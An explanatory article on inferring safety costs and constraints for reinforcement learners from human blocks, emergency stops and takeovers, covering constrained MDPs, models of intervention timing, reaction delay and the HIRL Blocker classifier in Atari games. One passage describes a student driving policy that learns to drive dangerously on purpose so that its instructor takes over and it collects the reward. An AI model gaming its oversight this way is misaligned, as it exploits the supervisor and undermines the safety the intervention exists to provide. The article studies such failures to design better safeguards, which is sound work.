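# Learning safety costs and constraints from where humans intervene

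## Costs, constraints and human overrides in reinforcement learning

Methods for learning constraints from human intervention, mostly from robotics and machine learning, infer a safety rule from the moments when a person overrides a machine. The machine usually learns by trial and error, and might be a robot arm, a car in a simulator or a program that plays a video game. A human supervisor watches it and occasionally intervenes by blocking an action, pressing a stop button or taking the controls. The methods use a log of these interventions to produce something a computer can apply without the supervisor, such as a classifier that rejects dangerous actions or a function that scores how dangerous a situation is.

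### Reward, value and cost

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error towards a numerical goal. Researchers model the task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$; for a car, that means its position, its speed and whatever surrounds it. The machine takes an action $a$, such as braking, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. The machine also receives a reward $r(s,a)$, a number that the designer chose to measure progress on the task. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

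$$G_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

A value function gives the same sum from a chosen starting point. The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Many algorithms estimate $Q$ from experience and improve the policy by preferring actions with high estimates. The same definition works for any numerical signal, so a designer who replaces the reward with a count of accidents gets a forecast of accidents.

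Reward alone draws no line between a poor action and a forbidden one. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) draws it with a second function, the cost $c(s,a)$, which measures danger and nothing else, and with a limit $d$ on its expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\; G_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, give the general version of the constrained formalism, with several cost functions and a threshold for each. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making this formalism the standard for safe exploration, and Wachi, Shen and Sui describe the constrained approach as prevalent in a later survey.

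The usual way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on cost. The price is a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda\ge 0$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; G_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

While $\lambda$ stays fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r-\lambda c$, and standard algorithms can work on it. Alongside this learning, the algorithm compares the policy's cost $J_c(\pi)$ with the limit $d$ and updates $\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d))$, where $\eta$ is a step size. $\lambda$ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls towards zero while it is below.

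Suppose a delivery car can drive its route fast, for 100 points a trip at an expected cost of 0.5, or slowly, for 80 points at a cost of 0.1. The limit $d$ on the average cost is 0.25. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost gives penalized scores of $100-0.5\lambda$ and $80-0.1\lambda$, which tie at $\lambda=50$. The best policy within the limit drives fast on 37.5% of trips, for an average cost of 0.25 and an average of 87.5 points. At $\lambda=50$ both driving fast and driving slowly score 75, and adding back $\lambda d=12.5$ also gives 87.5. The penalized and constrained problems therefore have the same optimal value, which is called a zero duality gap. CMDPs have this property, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites it as the reason its method converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data.

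With finite data, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the cost against the reward, tends to overshoot. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) found the plain update of the multiplier highly unstable in their driving simulator. They replaced it with a PID controller, a standard device from control engineering, which sets the multiplier from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and the excess's rate of change.

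### Why the constraint stays out of the reward

A single penalty picked by hand may not produce the right policy, even though the algorithm also subtracts $\lambda c$ from the reward. In the delivery example, any penalty below 50 makes fast driving optimal, which breaks the limit, and any penalty above 50 makes slow driving optimal, which gives up 7.5 points a trip for more safety than the limit requires. At exactly 50, every mixture ties, so the penalty doesn't single out the right one. *Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning generally, argues that a penalty coefficient determines which problem the algorithm solves, whereas the step size for a multiplier affects only how well it solves the stated problem. In one of its experiments, no penalty in a sweep across six orders of magnitude hit the 70% target.

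The problem gets worse when one safety rule has to cover several tasks. Suppose a second route doubles the rewards, to 200 points for driving fast and 160 for driving slowly, with the same costs. The limit of 0.25 still applies unchanged, but the old penalty of 50 now makes fast driving optimal, at twice the permitted cost. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that for two tasks with the same constraints, there may be no single penalty function that makes the right policy optimal in both.

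*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes a related difficulty in inferring the rule from behaviour. If danger is only a penalty, an observer who sees a driver swing wide cannot tell whether the driver was avoiding the penalty or preferred that path.

Chou and colleagues also write that an autonomous car must avoid collisions absolutely, which a CMDP doesn't guarantee because $J_c(\pi)\le d$ only bounds an average. The delivery car above, for example, meets its limit while driving riskily on three trips in eight. Setting $d$ to zero fixes this in theory, but a machine that learns costs by trial and error has to incur them first during training. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Trial without Error* by declaring certain outcomes in Atari video games catastrophic. In two of the games, the program never stopped causing catastrophes,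 even though the penalty for one was larger than anything it could earn in an episode. Their remedy was a person who could step in before the action took effect.

A person is also useful because the cost function is often missing. Most work on CMDPs assumes that the designer supplies $c$, but Low and Kumar (2025) object in *TRACES* that writing down $c$ requires anticipating every possible unsafe behaviour. Driving is the standard example. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) point out in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* that travel time makes an easy reward, but a cost for driving has to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and much else, and people disagree about what counts as unsafe.

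### Blocks, emergency stops and takeovers

Supervisors override machines in three main ways, and each leaves a different record.

A **block** rejects a single action before it reaches the environment. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the supervisor sees the state and the action that the program proposes. If the action is catastrophic, the supervisor substitutes a safe one and the program receives a penalty. The log holds the state, the proposed action and a yes-or-no label. The labels are precise because each refers to one action in one state, and numerous because the supervisor judges every frame. However, a human had to watch every frame for four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. Blocking also suits only some dangers. Saunders and colleagues restricted their experiments to "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which a change of course can still avert at the last moment.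 In the game Pong, the error that loses a point may occur hundreds of frames earlier, so a block at the end can't prevent the loss.

An **emergency stop** ends the run. Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, imagine a large red button that the supervisor presses when the machine leaves some set of acceptable states, which nobody has to write down. The machine then receives no further reward. Pressing the button doesn't show what the machine should have done instead or which earlier action was at fault. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore log both the state and the whole policy in use at the time, reasoning that a supervisor reacts to where the machine is heading as well as to where it is. They keep a second log of runs that nobody stopped.

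*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies human stops as implicit feedback, a side effect of ordinary supervision, and describes them as containing too little information to teach a reward on their own. Poletti and colleagues need less information from stops, because their learner observes the reward directly and uses stops only to learn the cost. On some machines, stopping can itself fail. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) uses a learned policy for how a humanoid robot should stop and a separate estimator for whether it still can.

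In a **takeover**, the supervisor controls the machine for a while and then hands it back, as a driving instructor does. This gives the richest record of the three because it includes the machine's own approach, the moment the person stepped in, and the person's corrective actions. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) label the early part of the machine's run good enough, because the supervisor let it pass, and the last stretch before the takeover bad. The supervisor's actions become examples to copy, although the first states of the takeover may also count as bad, since the person started from a poor position. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) applies this labelling to ordinary drivers, with a bad stretch that runs from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the driver returns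 control. The engineer has to choose how long "shortly" is, because it can't be determined from the record.

Human takeovers are common in current robotics. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested HIL-SERL, an established system for training robot arms with a human operator. They measured an average human intervention rate of 54% across five tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. HIL-SERL stores the operator's corrections both as ordinary experience and as demonstrations. This improves the robot's skill at the task but doesn't produce a separate description of what the operator was trying to prevent.

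### Interventions as samples of an unwritten rule

The methods in this field assume that the supervisor has an unwritten safety rule that is good enough to act on, and they try to recover it. Formally, the intervention rule $h(s,a)$ is the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the machine is in state $s$ and about to take action $a$. We can't observe $h$ directly, but each supervised step gives a sample from it, which is 1 if the person steps in and 0 if not. A thousand supervised steps with twelve interventions give a thousand samples, because the steps without an intervention also count. Spencer and colleagues build their method on the observation that letting the machine carry on is also a judgement.

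Two features of these samples complicate the inference. They come only from states that the machine visited, so the log has no information about other states. Also, $h$ describes a person's behaviour, which reflects caution, attention and other motives as well as danger. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports that people also take over when progress stalls.

The most direct way to get a constraint from a log is to ignore the second complication and use the intervention itself as the cost, as Peng and colleagues do. They base their setup on a student driver with an instructor, although in their experiments a ready-made driving policy plays the instructor. Each step under the instructor's control has a cost of 1, and the CMDP's limit caps the expected total per episode. Without this cap, the student can learn to drive dangerously on purpose, because the instructor then takes over and the student collects the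 reward for the instructor's good driving. This is a sensible way to make a learner independent, but using the same cost to measure danger assumes that the supervisor steps in exactly where danger begins.

### The braking car

A car heads straight for a wall at 20 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 8 m/s², so it needs $v^2/2b = 20^2/(2\times 8)=25$ metres to stop. Its human supervisor takes over when the wall is 45 metres away. Three sets of states matter in this example.

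| Set | Extent at 20 m/s | What fixes its boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Failure set: the accident itself | 0 m, contact with the wall | What people count as an accident |
| Unavoidable-failure set: no available action prevents the accident | Under 25 m | Speed and brakes: 6.25 m at 10 m/s, 50 m at 20 m/s if the brakes manage only 4 m/s² |
| Takeover set: the supervisor in fact intervenes | Under 45 m | The supervisor's judgement and margin for error |

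Control engineers call the set of states where failure is unavoidable a backward reachable tube. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the states from which no way of driving is sure to avoid failure under the worst disturbance, such as wind or a slippery surface. The researchers computed the tube for two simulated cars near the same round obstacle, and it was larger for the car with weaker controls.

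They also prove that an observer who sees only safe behaviour cannot distinguish this set from the failure set. A driver who never hits the wall also never comes within 25 metres of it at 20 m/s, because from there a collision is unavoidable. The instructions "avoid the wall" and "avoid the last 25 metres at this speed" therefore have the same best policies.

A takeover log adds a line at 45 metres, where the supervisor takes over. A learner that equates the takeover set with the unavoidable-failure set treats every position inside that line as unrecoverable, even though the car can still stop if it brakes between 45 and 25 metres. At full speed the car covers those 20 metres in one second, and the supervisor had good reason to keep that margin. But a constraint that treats the margin as a physical limit produces false alarms throughout it, blocking safe actions.

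The error grows if the learner also leaves speed out of the rule. Suppose every approach in the log happened at 20 m/s. Distance alone then explains the takeovers perfectly, and the learned rule may be "never closer than 45 metres". A car at 5 m/s could no longer park by the wall, even though it needs only about 1.6 metres to stop. A car at 20 m/s would have to start braking at 70 metres, because it needs 25 metres to stop before the 45-metre limit, which already includes that stopping distance.

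The takeover line can also lie closer to the wall than the physical one. On a surface where braking is limited to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop. If the human takes over at 45 metres, the car hits the wall at about 6 m/s even under full braking. A constraint copied from dry-road takeovers would then miss the danger between 50 and 45 metres.

Whether a learner can find the 25-metre line depends partly on the kind of intervention. If the supervisor blocks the car's action at 45 metres, the learner gets only a label at that distance. An emergency stop that resets the simulation leaves no record of what would have happened next. A takeover records the braking. If the supervisor brakes as hard as possible, the car stops 20 metres from the wall, and the trace shows the full margin. If the supervisor brakes gently, at 4.5 m/s², the car stops about half a metre from the wall. That trace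 makes 45 metres look like the distance the car needed, and only someone who knows how hard the car can brake could tell that it needed less.

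## When and why people take over

In the braking example, the supervisor took over at 45 metres. To infer what the supervisor was trying to prevent, a learner has to assume something about how people decide to step in. Researchers have written down several versions of this intervention rule $h$, often to build simulated supervisors, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. Depending on the version, people react to a single bad action, a prediction of what the machine is about to do, or a stretch of poor progress.

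### Formulas for the intervention rule

The simplest rule compares the machine's action with the one the supervisor would have taken. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give it this form:

$$h(s,a)=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a)>\delta\\ 1-p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $a_h$ is the supervisor's own choice of action, $Q$ is the value function the supervisor uses to judge actions, and $\delta$ is the loss in value the supervisor tolerates. The probability $p$ is close to 1. If it is 0.95, the remaining 5% covers both overlooked errors and needless interventions, so the supervisor intervenes five times on average in a faultless run of 100 steps. The rule separates judging actions from choosing them, so a supervisor can have a good $Q$ but a poor $a_h$, just as a passenger can notice bad driving without being a good driver.

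Luo and colleagues tested how much the timing of interventions matters by training a learner that received no task reward, only a penalty for the action just before an intervention. Some simulated supervisors followed the rule and others intervened at random. On a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score, the learner averaged 104 with the rule and 67 with random interventions on a walking task, and 78 and 35 on a task of turning a pen with a robotic hand. The timing is therefore very informative if supervisors follow something like this rule, but Luo and colleagues warn that the rule may not fully represent how real people intervene. They also trained a real robot arm with a human operator and reached 100% success at inserting a peg, though this result doesn't show whether the operator followed the rule.

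With a moving robot there is usually no time to check each action before it takes effect, so the supervisor has to act on a prediction. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore replace the machine's actual action with the supervisor's picture of the machine, which they write as a policy $\hat\pi$:

$$h(s)=\sum_{a}\pi_h(a\mid s)\;\Phi\Big(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[Q(s,a')\big]-c\Big)$$

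$\pi_h(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the supervisor would choose action $a$, and $c$ is the effort of stepping in. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, with $\Phi(0)=0.5$. A model that uses $\Phi$ this way is called a probit model.

In Korkmaz and Bıyık's example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop, and people are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. Suppose the supervisor would steer around the jar, an action with a value of 0, and believes that the robot has a 30% chance of knocking it down. If breaking a glass jar has a value of −10, leaving the robot alone has an expected value of −3. With $c=1$, the probability of a takeover is $\Phi(3-1)$, or 98%. If the jar is plastic and its fall has a value of only −1, the probability is $\Phi(0.3-1)$, or 24%. If the jar is glass but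 the supervisor thinks the robot has only a 5% chance of hitting it, the probability is also low, at $\Phi(0.5-1)$, or 31%. Few takeovers near an object can therefore mean that the object matters little or that the supervisor trusts the robot around it. The learner has to estimate both from the same log, and Korkmaz and Bıyık train one neural network for the supervisor's preferred actions and another for the supervisor's mental model of the robot.

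Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model on ten people who supervised a real arm as it tried to fit an octagonal block through a hole. The participants first watched three runs to get an idea of what the arm could do. The model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always guessing "no takeover", which was right 60–70% of the time. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge two weaknesses. The model assumes that the supervisor's picture of the robot is accurate, and it uses only the present state, so it cannot represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers.

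*Q-OIL* proposes a rule that does look back:

$$h_t=\begin{cases}q_1 & \text{if } V(s_t)-V(s_{t-k})<\kappa\\ q_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the machine acts as well as possible from then on, so $V(s_t)-V(s_{t-k})$ measures the progress over the last $k$ steps. When progress falls below the threshold $\kappa$, the probability of a takeover rises from $q_0$ to $q_1$. Poletti and colleagues give another probabilistic rule, for emergency stops, along with a survey of 100 people.

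### What eight people did in simulation

The progress rule came from a pilot study. Eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three manipulation tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 transitions (single steps from one state to the next). Participants watched the arm through two camera views and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. To judge the actions, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value functions as $Q$ and $V$.

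People tended to take over after $V$ had plateaued or dropped. Recent progress was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and every task. The ratio between the value of the robot's action and the value of the best action was nearly the same at takeovers as at other times, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions.

The researchers then fitted a single progress rule to all participants and tasks. The best window was $k=9$ steps and the best threshold was $\kappa=-0.158$, with takeover probabilities of $q_1=0.599$ and $q_0=0.377$. They compared its predictions on held-out data with those of two other rules, but not with those of the probit model.

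| Rule | Precision: share of predicted takeovers that happened | Recall: share of actual takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Value gap of the present action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress is the best of the three predictors, but about five in six of the takeovers it predicted didn't happen. Both formulas evidently leave out much of what makes people step in.

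The participants' corrections were also far from optimal. After a typical corrective action, the task took 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from finishing than when the person took control. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. These figures measure speed rather than safety, and some of the gap comes from differences in approach, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Still, a learner that treats every correction as the right action will copy many that slow the task down.

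Researchers mainly use simulated supervisors to decide which learning algorithm is best, so *Q-OIL* also checks whether each rule leads to the same decision as real people. Four people supervised six algorithms on two tasks, in 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress rule produced the same ranking (a rank correlation of 1.0), while those that followed the value-gap and random rules matched it less closely. The test is small, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six lowers the correlation only to 0.94, and two of the five algorithms compared with *Q-OIL* were versions of it with a component removed.

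The paper describes the eight participants as intervening when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress. If those were their instructions, the main finding partly reflects the instructions. The only thing at stake was whether a simulated arm would finish its task, so the study is decent evidence about how people help a struggling robot but weak evidence about how they guard against accidents.

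### A takeover with no danger in sight

The progress rule can trigger a takeover when nothing is dangerous. Suppose an arm gets a reward of 1 for putting a can in a bin. With *Q-OIL*'s discount factor of 0.99, a state $n$ steps from success has a value of $0.99^n$. Nine steps ago, the gripper was holding the can 20 steps from success, so the value was 0.818. The can then slipped and now stands on the table, 45 steps from success, so the value is 0.636. The change of −0.182 is below the fitted threshold of −0.158, so the probability of a takeover rises from 0.377 to 0.599.

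A person might take over while a robot's empty gripper is above a table, even though the can is intact, the table is clear and nobody is nearby. If the learner assigns a cost of 1 to every takeover, as Peng and colleagues do, this takeover becomes evidence for a constraint against having an empty gripper above a table.

If the arm instead hovers 30 steps from success, each wasted step loses only 0.007 in value. A value-gap rule won't trigger on that unless $\delta$ is tiny. Over nine steps, though, a competent arm would have gained 0.07 and this one has gained nothing, so a progress rule with a threshold of 0.03 would trigger. The fitted rule would not, because its threshold is negative. *Q-OIL* describes people as intervening when progress stalls, but its fitted rule triggers only when value falls.

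### Imminent harm, wrong routes and getting stuck

Supervisors give many reasons for stepping in that have nothing to do with danger. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Some intervened because the robot was stuck against a wall, and others because it was going back along a tunnel it had already explored. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck, since it sometimes freed itself. Participants in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) relied on similar cues, such as the robot standing still, slowing down or revisiting explored areas. Parents seem to reason in a related way. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models how parents decide whether to take over from a child, and finds that one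 of the two main factors is how likely they think the child is to succeed.

People may take over for at least three reasons that look the same in a log. A person supervising a self-driving car might brake because the car is about to hit a cyclist, steer because it is about to miss its exit, or press the accelerator because it has been stuck at an empty junction for a minute. A safety learner that gives every takeover a cost of 1 treats all three as danger.

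When people take over to correct a wrong route, the learned constraint makes sense only for some destinations. The road beyond a missed exit is as safe as any other and is the right route on some trips, but the constraint blocks it on every trip. These false alarms defeat the purpose of keeping costs separate from rewards.

A learned constraint that treats a stuck car as dangerous can make an accident more likely. Standing still is often the safest thing a car can do, and a safety filter may well rely on it as a fallback. If the constraint penalizes standing still, a car waiting for a gap in traffic can reduce its penalty by pulling out too early.

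Merging the reasons also makes the limit in a CMDP hard to interpret. Suppose that in 100 trips, one version of the car gets stuck ten times and another has ten near-collisions. Both have an average cost of 0.1 per trip, so either both meet a given limit on the average or both exceed it.

In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık criticises methods that penalise every intervention equally, because they lose information about what the person wanted. The timing of a correction may also be more informative about goals than about constraints. In experiments with a robot arm, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) found that the timing of a person's intervention helped to predict where they wanted the arm to go, but did little to identify the task's more precise constraints.

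A learner that knows the task reward could set aside the takeovers that poor progress explains and learn the cost from the rest. This would only partly work, because a car about to crash also has a falling value if a crash ends the trip. Asking the supervisor for the reason would be more direct. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, did something similar by having a human expert rate each takeover of a simulated car from 1 to 4, and they note that the ratings can be made after all the data is collected. But their scale measures how late the takeover came. Level 2 covers a car that will crash within ten steps, has slowed down substantially or has missed a clear chance to complete its task, so it mixes all three reasons.

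### Reaction delay

Even if people only intervened to prevent harm, the log would record when they acted, not when they saw the need. In the braking example, a supervisor who decides to brake at 45 metres and needs a second to react starts braking at 25 metres, the last point at which the car can still stop. A constraint copied from that log has no safety margin. Correcting for the delay by a fixed distance doesn't work, because the same delay shifts the record by only 10 metres at 10 m/s.

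Some delays are much longer than a reflex. In Zhu and colleagues' driving experiments, the expert sometimes didn't react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but may have waited to see whether the car would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues model this with a rule that adds up errors over the last $w$ steps. The supervisor intervenes when

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i)>\theta$$

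where $c^*$ is the supervisor's private measure of how bad each action is. An attentive supervisor has a low threshold $\theta$ and reacts to small errors. A distracted one has a high threshold, so small errors pile up first, although one severe error can exceed the threshold at once.

Late takeovers make worse training data because they show how to escape danger rather than how to avoid it. Zhu and colleagues measured this effect by training a simulated humanoid robot with an established method that imitates corrections, which came from a computer program acting as the expert. Compared with the same amount of data from prompt corrections, late corrections led to about three times as many runs ending early and 20% less reward.

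Delay does more damage if the learner relies on timing alone. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) delayed a simulated supervisor's emergency stops by a fixed number of steps. The success rate of Luo and colleagues' method fell from 62% with no delay to 1% with a 32-step delay, because the penalty was no longer applied near the action that caused the stop. A method that also stayed close to an earlier, partly competent policy kept a success rate of about 99%. Spencer and colleagues' method can tolerate short delays because it labels a whole stretch before each takeover.

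### Trust, experience and attention

A supervisor's threshold can also change over time. Zhu and colleagues assume that people trust a machine more as it improves and therefore step in later. They built this into their experiments by raising the target threshold during training, but didn't test whether trust has that effect.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did test it, in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, and found nearly the opposite. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to place a shape in the hole of the matching colour. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for some participants and 25% for others. People were more sensitive to the competent robot's mistakes, at least when its movements were direct or made its goal obvious, and they were more prone to correct it when it was about to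 succeed anyway. They tended to withhold corrections that the incompetent robot needed. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later.

Effort may explain some of this, since the incompetent robot needed a physical push in 48 of 64 attempts. The study also compared different people with different robots, so it doesn't show how one person's threshold for intervening changes as a robot improves. But people let errors pass from the robot that most needed correcting, which undermines the assumption that a lack of intervention means approval.

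Experience also affects when people take over. In Jiang and colleagues' tunnel study, novices stepped in earlier than people who knew more about robots, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. The robot didn't explore a significantly larger area after a novice's intervention than it did alone, so stepping in early didn't help much. The novices were still as confident as the most experienced group, though that group had only five people. A log that pools several supervisors therefore mixes several thresholds for taking over, and the most cautious threshold isn't necessarily the best informed. Pronovost and colleagues point out that one supervisor's threshold can also vary, since the same person may be strict where safety is at stake and relaxed elsewhere.

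None of these studies tracked supervisors as they grew tired. The closest evidence on divided attention comes from *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, where participants found it difficult to watch the robot while classifying objects. In the probit model, fatigue would plausibly raise the effort $c$. If $c$ rises from 1 to 3 in the glass jar example, the probability of a takeover falls from 98% to 50%, even though neither the jar nor the robot has changed. A learner that assumes a constant threshold would infer that the robot had become safer around the jar.

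Recording the threshold along with the takeover helps. Zhu and colleagues trained their simulated car on a busy highway twice, once with the expert's ratings of how late each takeover came and once with the threshold planned for that stage of the experiment. With the expert's ratings, 34% of drives ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 58% with the planned values.

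## Classifiers trained to imitate a human blocker

A learner can copy a supervisor's decisions without modeling why people intervene. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues trained an image classifier to predict which actions a human would block in an Atari game, then let it replace the human. They called the classifier a Blocker and the scheme human-intervention reinforcement learning, or HIRL. Their networks were tiny by current standards, but the problems they ran into still affect safety classifiers built from large language models.

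### From a log of blocks to a Blocker

HIRL first collects the log of blocks described earlier, in which a person judges each action $a$ that the program proposes in state $s$. The label is $y=1$ if the person blocked the action and $y=0$ if not.

The game then pauses while the researchers fit a convolutional neural network, a kind of classifier that scans an image for small visual patterns. Its inputs are the game screen and the proposed action, and its output is a number $p(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

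$$L=-\sum_i\Big[y_i\ln p(s_i,a_i)+(1-y_i)\ln\big(1-p(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

which punishes confident mistakes most. If the person blocked an action, an output of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss and an output of 0.01 adds 4.6. Once the network performs well on a part of the log that the researchers kept out of training, the person leaves. From then on the Blocker checks every action and hands out the penalties, and it never retires.

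The Blocker also needs a substitute for each action it blocks. In Pong, the substitute was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the proposed action without the shot. In Road Runner, the program had to choose again until the Blocker permitted an action. To leave the program at least one option, the Blocker always permitted the action it rated least dangerous, even if every action was dangerous.

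*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) describes a system by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a safe policy learned from human demonstrations. Goecks and colleagues instead used a person's takeovers of a simulated drone to retrain the drone's own policy, without a classifier. This took 32% less data on average than training on demonstrations alone, but it leaves no separate component that could check another drone's actions.

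### Setting the threshold

Someone has to choose the threshold $\tau$ above which the Blocker blocks. A low threshold produces false alarms, and a high one produces misses. Suppose that a miss costs $C_m$, a false alarm costs $C_f$, and $p$ is an accurate probability of danger. Blocking then has the lower expected cost when $p\,C_m>(1-p)\,C_f$, so the best threshold is

$$\tau=\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

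If a miss is 999 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.001.

Saunders and colleagues didn't quantify these costs. They proposed starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raising it until the program could learn the game. The result is roughly the most cautious Blocker that still leaves the task learnable. But learnability doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the Blocker lets through at that setting.

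The network's output may also be a poor estimate of the probability that an action is dangerous. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, the researchers gave blocked and permitted actions equal total weight in training, which stops a network from scoring well by ignoring the rare dangerous cases but also inflates its output. If one frame in 166 is dangerous, as in the Pong log, a network trained this way outputs 0.5 for an action that has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore very cautious for this network, though it would be far too permissive for one trained without the weighting.

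Test data can't show whether a Blocker is safe enough when dangerous examples are scarce. The Pong log contained only 120 of them. Even if a Blocker caught all of 120 new examples, its true miss rate could be as high as 2.5% at the 95% confidence level.

*Learn then Bet* (2026) offers a more principled way to decide when to intervene on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. One of its monitors checks for runs that reach 100 steps or repeat an expensive action. A betting rule accumulates the evidence and triggers the intervention. This method has statistical guarantees on false interventions and detection, but not on whether the intervention helps.

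### Three Atari games

Saunders and colleagues chose one outcome in each game to count as catastrophic. Two of them did the 4.5 hours of human supervision, and the Blocker then supervised for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The program shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
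| Road Runner | The bird loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without supervision |

Without supervision, the programs caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Blocker didn't noticeably slow learning, and the programs that trained under it scored much better than those that only received penalties. In Road Runner, the Blocker still let through one death every 10,000 frames.

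In Space Invaders, the program starts on the left of the screen. After the supervisor blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. It rarely went near the other two barriers, so the log had few examples of shots at them. The researchers estimated that collecting enough would have taken 70 hours, so they started some games with the program in the centre or on the right. Effective supervision can therefore leave the Blocker with too little training data, because a program that learns from its first few blocks stops producing examples of dangerous actions.

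A Blocker is a separate component, so it can supervise programs other than the one that produced its log. Saunders and colleagues tested the Pong Blocker on programs with different network designs, on one with a different learning algorithm, and on one that had earlier trained on a version of Pong with rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe in every test, and the programs still mastered the game.

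### Why a penalty alone kept failing

The baseline program in these experiments kept causing catastrophes despite a huge penalty. A human blocked its catastrophic actions at first, but no Blocker replaced the human afterwards. In Pong, the program learned to avoid most catastrophes, but their frequency levelled off above zero.

There were two plausible causes. The program chose its actions partly at random, so it might occasionally have picked a bad one. Or continued training might have overwritten what it had learned about the danger, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To tell these apart, the researchers took the program that had played under the Blocker and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe with randomness and learning each switched on or off.

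| Choice of actions | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable action | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Partly random | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | 0 | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while the program was still learning made attempts at catastrophic actions more frequent. Freezing the network reduced them with or without the randomness. Even after the program had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3.

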